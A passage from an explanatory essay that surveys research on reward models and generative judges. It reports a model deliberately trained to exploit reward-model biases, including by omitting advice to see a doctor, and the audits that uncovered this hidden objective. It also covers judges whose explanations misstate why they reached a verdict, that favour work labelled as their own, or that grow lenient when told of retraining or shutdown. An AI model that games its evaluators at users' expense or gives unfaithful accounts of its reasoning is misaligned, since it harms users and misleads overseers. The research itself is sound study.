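If a model adds chocolate to recipes after training on recipes with chocolate, it may have learned nothing more than a habit. Both teams therefore held back five biases from the second stage. The model had read about these five, but Sheshadri and colleagues removed every training example in which their classifiers found that one of them applied or could have applied. (They count 52 biases in one place and 51 in another, of which 46 were used in training.)

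The researchers then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five from training and five held back, and checked how often the model's answers exploited the bias. DPO increased exploitation of both kinds. One of the held-back claims is that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word. A model that had learned only the habits it was trained on, such as adding chocolate or decimal places, wouldn't add color words in Spanish. To do so, it has to combine something it has read with a general tendency to do whatever reward models favor, which is why the researchers speak of an objective.

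The documents could explain some of this even if the copy had no objective. Language models can take up a behavior just from reading that models like them show it, so the copy might have exploited the held-back biases somewhat after the first stage. But exploitation of those biases still rose in the second stage, which contained almost no examples of it.

A comparison with plain imitation offers some evidence that DPO taught the model an objective rather than habits. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to copy high-scoring answers, without contrasting them with low-scoring ones, it exploited the trained biases more and the held-back ones less than before. However, the researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-back bias could have applied but didn't. A model that copies those examples learns not to exploit the bias, whereas DPO teaches it nothing about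 a bias that neither answer in a pair shows. Imitation may therefore have failed to extend to the held-back biases more because of the filter than because of any limit on what imitation can teach.

A harder test used preferences that weren't in the documents. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then answered a question about a different article. In some versions the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. The original Haiku model's tendency to follow reward models' preferences more than the others' grew by 11 percentage points over training. For the Llama copy, the increase was small and the margins of error largely overlapped, so the evidence for a general objective is weaker in the model that most later researchers have studied.

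Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the copy's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the model quoted a population, added a needless decimal place, recommended a movie or urged someone to vote, and also when it processed the invented documents. One would expect a shared feature if a single tendency produced many behaviors. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, and the researchers don't report switching it off to see whether the behavior stopped.

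### What auditors found

Four teams of researchers investigated Anthropic's original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. They drew on evidence including the model's behavior, its internal features and its training data. Some tricks worked by taking the model out of its usual role. When auditors had it continue a passage about an assistant in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of the messages did. Both tricks almost always failed on the Llama copy. Anthropic later gave an AI investigator the same challenge, and it also found the objective, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

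Later methods found traces of the documents more directly. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary text through both the copy and the original Llama and recorded which next tokens training had made more likely by the largest amount. These often included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of chemical elements, and together they pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual text, color words appeared too. The preference training had left out the bias about color words, so that trace probably comes from the documents. The trace is good evidence of what the model had learned, but a network can carry such traces without acting on them.

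In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model to explain its behaviour. They trained a small set of additional weights that stay off while the model answers, then switch on so that it can review the answer more candidly. With these weights on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of those that did not. Without them, it flagged none of its own answers. One review included the words "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically".

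The reviewer may only be recognizing a bias described in the documents, even though this comes close to a confession of motive. Anyone who had read the documents could spot a needless population figure and match it to a bias, whoever wrote the answer. The comparison model, an ordinary Llama, caught 46.1% of the biased answers, but it had not been trained on the documents. A fairer comparison would be a Llama trained on the documents but not trained to act on them. If it did as well as the reviewer, the reviews would show that the model recognizes the biases, not that it knows why it wrote what it did.

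Statements that researchers draw out of a model can also be false. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 other models, made by planting 14 behaviors in two ways and adding two kinds of training against confession. One tool adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have. These false leads misdirected the AI investigator, which succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat.

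The best tool in that study had a second language model write many passages for the target to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate to 58.0%, counting an audit as successful if at least one of ten guesses was right. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents about their own behavior, which were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. Stated beliefs may help auditors in the same way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes another group of models with planted biases. Audits of these models based only on outputs succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79).

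### One piece of knowledge, two uses

Suppose someone asks the Anthropic model for a French onion soup recipe, and it adds chocolate. A reward model trained on the choices of a judge who likes chocolate in everything would score that soup higher than one without chocolate. Both networks have information about what a judge favors, but the reward model only outputs an estimate, and whoever reads it can still cook either soup. The Anthropic model writes the recipe, so anyone who follows it puts chocolate in the soup.

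A reward model could also apply its knowledge to new biases without pursuing anything. If its prompt included a report that the judge had started to favor bullet points, a good predictor should give bulleted answers higher scores, even if it had never seen an example. If the report were about some mathematician's tastes instead, the scores should barely change. The Haiku model showed the same pattern with the news articles, but in a reward model it would only be good forecasting. Transfer to new biases shows that a network has learned something general, but not whether that is a way of predicting what the judge favors or a tendency to supply it.

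We learn more from the harm to the user. Sheshadri and colleagues asked for test prompts where exploiting the bias would plainly spoil the answer. One invented bias is that reward models penalize advice to see a doctor. In a sample prompt for it, someone who has been vomiting blood for two days asks for home remedies. A model that doesn't advise seeing a doctor has sacrificed what the user needs for something reward models supposedly favour. In the experiment by Dietz and colleagues, the ordinary Llama objected to nearly half of the biased answers with no information about the biases, which suggests that the damage was often obvious.

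A reward model has no request to fulfill, so it can't fail a user in this way, but it could sacrifice accuracy. For example, it could give the worse soup a higher score because the higher-scoring soup would be served. The test proposed earlier for InstructGPT's reward model, which adds a line saying that a program will send the lowest-scoring response, is meant to detect this kind of sacrifice. If the scores departed from the judge's real choices whenever that would get a certain soup served, even under arrangements the network had never met in training, it would be hard to keep calling the network a predictor. A reward model could therefore show signs of pursuit in principle, but the audits described here examined models that write answers, so they provide no evidence about whether any existing reward model does so.

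The Anthropic model hasn't passed the strictest version of the test either. When it gives an ordinary user a recipe, no reward model scores the answer, so adding chocolate doesn't raise any score. A model that pursued high scores should leave the chocolate out once it learned that nobody would score the answer, or that the scorer penalized chocolate. A model that had only picked up a tendency to produce whatever it had read that reward models rate highly would include the chocolate anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report trying this. The closest result is the news-article test, in which the Haiku model's answers depended on whose preference it was. "Objective" is a fair word for a general tendency that produces many behaviors, including some that nobody trained directly, but whether the model pursues high scores is still an open question.

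### A planted goal and a played part

Where a goal came from doesn't determine whether it is a goal. Some may object that the model's objective proves little because researchers put it there. They wrote the documents, told the model to aim for high scores while it generated examples, and rewarded it for exploiting the biases. But a sheepdog herds because it was bred and trained to, and it still goes after a sheep that breaks away in a direction no sheep has taken before.

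The objection is stronger against conclusions about other models. An experiment that installs an objective on purpose can't show how often ordinary training produces one by accident. It may also make auditing look too easy. AuditBench points out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a network, while a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The success of three out of four teams is therefore an uncertain guide to how auditors would do with a goal that nobody had planted.

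Role-play is a more difficult objection. Perhaps the network has no objective and is only writing the lines of an assistant that has one. The AuditBench models fit this description well, since their developers trained Llama to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and reminded it of the name during the tests. There are hints of the same thing in the Anthropic model. The original sometimes gave the biases away when it wrote in a voice other than the assistant's, and the second voice in the copy criticized what the first had written. If the objective belonged to the network as a whole, the second voice might be expected to defend it. (Occasionally it did. Some reviews described the bias correctly and then argued that using it was legitimate.)

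It makes no difference to the person vomiting blood whether the advice comes from a network with a goal or from a character the network plays in every conversation, but it does matter for whether the network wants anything. An actor who plays a miser doesn't want the gold, and we can tell because he spends money normally when he leaves the theater. A language model can't leave the theater, but it can be prompted to play other characters. If the tendency vanished whenever the model took on a different role, as goblin mentions largely did in some of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it would make sense to attribute the tendency to the character. If the model exploited the biases as a pirate, a tutor and a translator, distinguishing the character from the network would explain little.

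Even if the language model is only role-playing, it still differs from a reward model. It plays the assistant by writing answers that serve the character's supposed aim at the user's expense. An ordinary reward model plays no character and writes nothing, so it has no comparable way to act out an aim, although its scores can still pass one network's leanings to another.

Those leanings may have started in a policy. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when a policy's better answers also tend to carry a bias, raters choose them for their quality, and the reward model trained on those choices can learn to favor the bias too.

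## Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a generative one writes several paragraphs about the responses before scoring them. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers at first only prompted language models to do this, then fine-tuned them, and more recently began training them by reinforcement learning. Policies are trained the same way, so generative reward models are the hardest kind to describe as pursuing nothing. Their written reasons may also show whether they understand why people prefer one response to another, but only if those reasons are related to the scores they give.

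### How DeepSeek's judge reaches a score

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek-GRM, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. It reads a prompt along with all the responses under comparison, then works in three steps:

1. It writes principles, meaning the criteria that matter for this prompt.
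2. It writes a critique of each response based on those principles.
3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

For the two birthday apologies, the model might list taking responsibility and making amends as principles, write that "I'm sorry you felt let down" does neither, and score the frank apology 8 and the evasive one 3.

In the first of two training stages, a language model wrote several judgments of responses from preference data. The researchers discarded judgments that disagreed with the recorded choice and comparisons that the model always got right, then trained the judge to imitate the rest. For some judgments, they told the model in advance which response was the recorded favorite. It sometimes took shortcuts in the critiques it then wrote, especially on reasoning tasks.

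The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge receives a reward of +1 if it gives the recorded favorite the highest score outright, and −1 otherwise. The principles and critiques receive no separate reward.

This reward treats close calls differently from the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose 55% of people would choose response A over response B. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the scores predicts 55%. Under DeepSeek's reward, a judge that always favors A earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, while one that favors A in 55% of its judgments earns 0.01. Training therefore pushes the judge to side with the majority every time. Scores of 6 and 5 also earn as much as scores of 10 and 1, so the size of the gap doesn't have to reflect how many people would agree.

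### Accuracy and repeated judgments

Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model from the same version of Gemma on all the data it could use. The table shows both models' scores on four benchmarks as percentages. The last column combines 32 judgments per comparison.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
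| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on average, but the ordinary model did better on half of the benchmarks, including the one that tests agreement with human preferences, where it stayed ahead even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 judgments.

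An ordinary reward model gives the same score each time it judges the same response. DeepSeek-GRM can write new principles each time, and a program adds up the scores. With its wording sampled at random, it averaged 67.9% with one judgment, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. If each judgment had an independent 68% chance of picking the right one of two responses, a majority of 32 would be right about 98% of the time. The small gain suggests that the judgments mostly repeat the same mistakes, although no judge could do well on comparisons where the recorded choice was unusual.

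The researchers got from 71.0% to 72.8% by training a second reward model to predict whether a judgment had reached the recorded verdict, then keeping the half of the 32 judgments that it rated highest. The second model is an ordinary reward model, so the best version of the system uses a model that doesn't write out its reasoning to grade the written judgments.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same reward but has the judge sort prompts first. For chat requests, the judge writes a weighted rubric. For math or code, it solves the problem and then compares the responses with its own solution. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best ordinary reward model. The ordinary model scored higher on RewardBench (95.1% against 90.9%). RM-R1's advantage came largely from RM-Bench, where it scored 91.8% on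 math and 74.1% on code, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%.

Writing out the reasoning seems to help most where a judge can work out the answer in writing. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which ordinary scorers took most of the top places overall but generative ones did better on mathematical reasoning.

The strongest successor in 2026 comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 83.9% and 78.8% for RM-R1. The ordinary reward models in their comparison scored at most 70.5% and 65.0%. These were Skywork's models from 2024, not the newer series that Fein and colleagues tested for bias, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasoning beats the best ordinary scorers.

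### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Wang and colleagues tested whether the reasons judges give for their choices match those of human experts. They split the experts' written reasons into separate points and counted how many of them also appeared in a judge's output. In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the character limit. They also noted one fault in B. OpenAI's o3-mini chose B too, but its output included none of these four points. The reasons it gave were the emoji and a heading that claimed the ads were under 100 characters, and it included no character count to check that claim. OpenAI's larger model o3 also chose B, and its output included three of the four points.

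Even the best of the 19 language models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's points a second expert would make. When one judge was trained with a reward only for correct verdicts, the share of expert points it recovered fell from 25% to 21%. Its explanations also became less specific. The share of its stated reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Careful checking rarely changes the verdict, so this reward does little to preserve it.

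The successor improved because its training multiplied the reward for the verdict by a second reward for matching the experts' reasons. The share of expert points rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. A policy trained with this judge scored 69% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62% for one trained with the judge rewarded only for verdicts.

Wang and colleagues call the original problem "deceptive alignment", a term that other researchers use for an AI that hides its goals. Their evidence shows that judges gave right answers with poor explanations, but it doesn't suggest that any judge was hiding something.

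*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with an explanation that misses the deciding point. In the paper's example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers a kind response to a clinical one, but gives its bullet points as the reason. On a set of expert-labeled comparisons, the explanation missed the deciding point in 51% of the correct verdicts from one version of RM-R1 and 33% from another.

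These mismatches may matter when a policy trains against the judge. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate as judges (74.7% and 74.1% on the same set), but RRM-32B's explanations missed the point in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each judge. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the other's performance collapsed. Since this compares only one pair of judges, something other than the explanations may have caused the difference.

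The mismatch rates also depend on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided which judgments matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest mismatch rate of any model, at 5.6%. That could be because its judgments were good, or because it was comparing its own reasoning with explanations it had written.

The story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues give another reason to be wary of rewarding a judge only for its verdicts. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 60% to 83%. A policy trained with the retrained judge reached an Elo rating of 803, but fell to 501 by the end of training, below the 542 of a policy trained with the original judge.

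### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A judge's explanation can accurately report a poor reason for its verdict. If bullet points decided the verdict on the presentation, the explanation was accurate, but the judge applied the wrong criterion for the request. If kindness decided it, the criterion was right and the explanation was wrong. Researchers could test which happened by removing the bullet points and running the judge again.

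Experiments suggest that the explanations judge models write often omit what influenced their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) planted cues about where a response came from or how recent it was, and found that the cues changed verdicts but the explanations almost never mentioned them. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) traces the problem to earlier work on language models, in which models used hints to reach answers and then left the hints out of their explanations. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of what produced a choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same argument about models that explain human decisions.

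If a judge gives its score before its explanation, the explanation can't have produced the score. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge is then writing reasons to justify a score it has already given. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 both write their reasons first, so the reasons can influence the verdict, but one response may already be the more likely winner before the network writes anything.

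DeepSeek's experiments give mixed evidence on whether the written reasoning affects the score. DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5% without the principles, so the principles seem to contribute something. But Liu and colleagues also tested a hybrid that writes a critique and then computes its score with an ordinary scoring layer. When they sampled it repeatedly, the scores hardly changed even though the critiques varied a lot, which suggests that much of the critique in that model doesn't affect the score. RM-R1's math results are probably the best evidence that written reasoning does affect the score, since a judge that has written out a solution has something definite to compare the responses with.

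A more direct test would replace the critique, before the judge gives its scores, with a passage claiming that the evasive apology accepts blame and the frank one does not. The judge should then favor the evasive apology if it relies on its critique, but not if it had already settled on a verdict. Wang and colleagues found a hint that a judge's verdicts don't always follow from its reasons. When they rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it began giving verdicts that contradicted them.

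A judge that writes out its reasoning can still fail to detect an empty response. Some model judges have given high marks to replies that contained only an opening phrase announcing a solution. Retraining on such replies, labeled as wrong, has greatly reduced this failure. But fixing known tricks may not make a judge reliable when optimization searches for new ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and judges that adapt to each other during training can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

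### Preference for their own work

A judge is often the same kind of model as the one it scores, so it may favor text from models like itself. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models that were better at recognizing their own writing also favored it more strongly, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). This could be a kind of loyalty or an effect of familiarity. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. Ordinary reward models also respond to familiar styles.

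The favored answers may also be better. To rule this out, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's rankings of its own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the outside judges did, and favored answers from its model family by about the same amount. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. If the judges had a stake in their own success, knowing which answers were theirs should have increased the bias, so familiarity is the better explanation.

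Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten language models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as characters and events, and had each model choose 20 of them, 30 times. The models then scored their own and one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. But some models made selections that nearly every judge rated highly, and two judges barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality falling on two neighboring scores. After the researchers excluded those two judges and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. A simple program could still identify which model had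 made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Labels produced a different result. The researchers told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

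Familiarity can't explain this, because the same selection scored higher or lower depending on the label. A stake in the outcome could explain it, and so could habits learned from human writing, in which people often defend their own work. Researchers could test these explanations by telling a judge that developers will shut down whichever model made the highest-scoring selection. A judge that wanted to protect itself should then give lower scores to selections labeled as its own, while a judge that had only learned to speak well of its own work should keep scoring them higher.

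### Leniency when a verdict has consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when their verdicts could affect another model. Three language models labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, a sentence added to the instructions described one of three consequences for the model that had supposedly written the responses: retraining if scores were low, permanent shutdown if scores were low, or deployment to millions of users if scores were high.

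The judges generally labeled fewer responses unsafe when the instructions included one of these sentences. The largest drop was for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses without an extra sentence and 23.3% with the sentence about deployment. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments.

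This comes close to the test proposed earlier for InstructGPT's reward model. A plain predictor of people's judgments should give the same verdict whatever happens afterwards, but these judges' verdicts changed depending on what would happen, and nothing in their explanations showed this.

The pattern fits poorly with a wish to protect other models, though. Shutdown is the worst of the three outcomes, so a protective judge should be most lenient when another model faces it. But for subtly harmful responses on the main safety benchmark, the average drop across the three judges was 6.4 percentage points for retraining, 4.3 for shutdown and 7.0 for deployment. A protective judge might well want another model to be deployed, but it's hard to see why it would do less to prevent shutdown than retraining. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given the judges a general tendency to avoid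 conflict.

The evidence for leniency is also weaker than it first appears. The reported 58 lenient comparisons out of 72 include those that showed no change. All three conditions share one baseline, so an unusually strict baseline would make all of them look lenient. Some of the leniency also corrected mistakes. One judge wrongly flagged 10.0% of the good responses at baseline and 7.3% with the extra sentences.

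Judges are often lenient when nothing is at stake. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers, and every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as complete. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave judges a few worked examples first. When three-quarters of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. Making three-quarters of them rejections had almost no effect.

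Suggestion can also make judges harsher. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added false claims to records of an AI agent's work. On four of five datasets, claims that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than claims that it had succeeded. A judge that is easily influenced by its prompt might soften a verdict after reading about retraining, even if it doesn't care what happens to anyone.

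The best way to separate these explanations is to reverse the consequences. If the instructions said that high scores would lead to shutdown, a judge acting to protect the other model should become stricter, while one that softens whenever the stakes sound serious should still become more lenient. Researchers could also replace the other model with a human writer or a spam filter, or describe it as a copy of the judge. If the judge is protecting models similar to itself, the effect should be largest for the copy.

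Gupta and colleagues tested general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 learned to match recorded choices, which might have made them less sensitive to such sentences.

### What remains of the case against appetite

The strongest reason to think that InstructGPT's reward model wants nothing was that its scores could not change the rankings it had to predict. The same is true of DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1. Both get rewards for their verdicts, but someone else made and recorded the choices beforehand, so they can get more reward only by predicting those choices better.

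This protection depends on how developers collect the data. If people read the judge's critique before choosing a response, and their choices determine the judge's reward, a persuasive critique could earn +1 by changing the reader's mind. Training would then favor persuasion as well as accuracy. This could produce a system that tries to make people agree with it, even though the same reward produces a predictor when the choices come from old records.

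The argument that a reward model takes no action doesn't apply to one that writes out its reasoning before scoring. DeepSeek-GRM receives the competing responses together, and it writes principles partly because similar principles led to correct verdicts in training. This is a kind of selection by results, and the result is matching the recorded label. If such a model has any desire, the most likely one is to be right, but the training alone doesn't establish even that. Turner's argument about policies applies here too, since reward may strengthen useful ways of judging without creating a desire for reward or for a correct verdict.

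Developers can freeze a generative judge, as they did InstructGPT's reward model, so that its scores don't change it. But when a policy grades its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 did in training on tasks that are hard to check, the scores help change the network that gave them. If that network gives familiar writing slightly higher scores, it could make such writing more common and then score it highly again, all without wanting anything. But if the network did have a stake in what it became, it could use its scores to influence the outcome.

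A program can still reverse the use of a generative judge's scores by keeping the lowest-scoring response. With InstructGPT's reward model, the scores stayed the same because the model had no information about the program. But a generative judge's prompt can describe how a program will use its scores, and the experiments on consequences suggest that such a description can change the scores.
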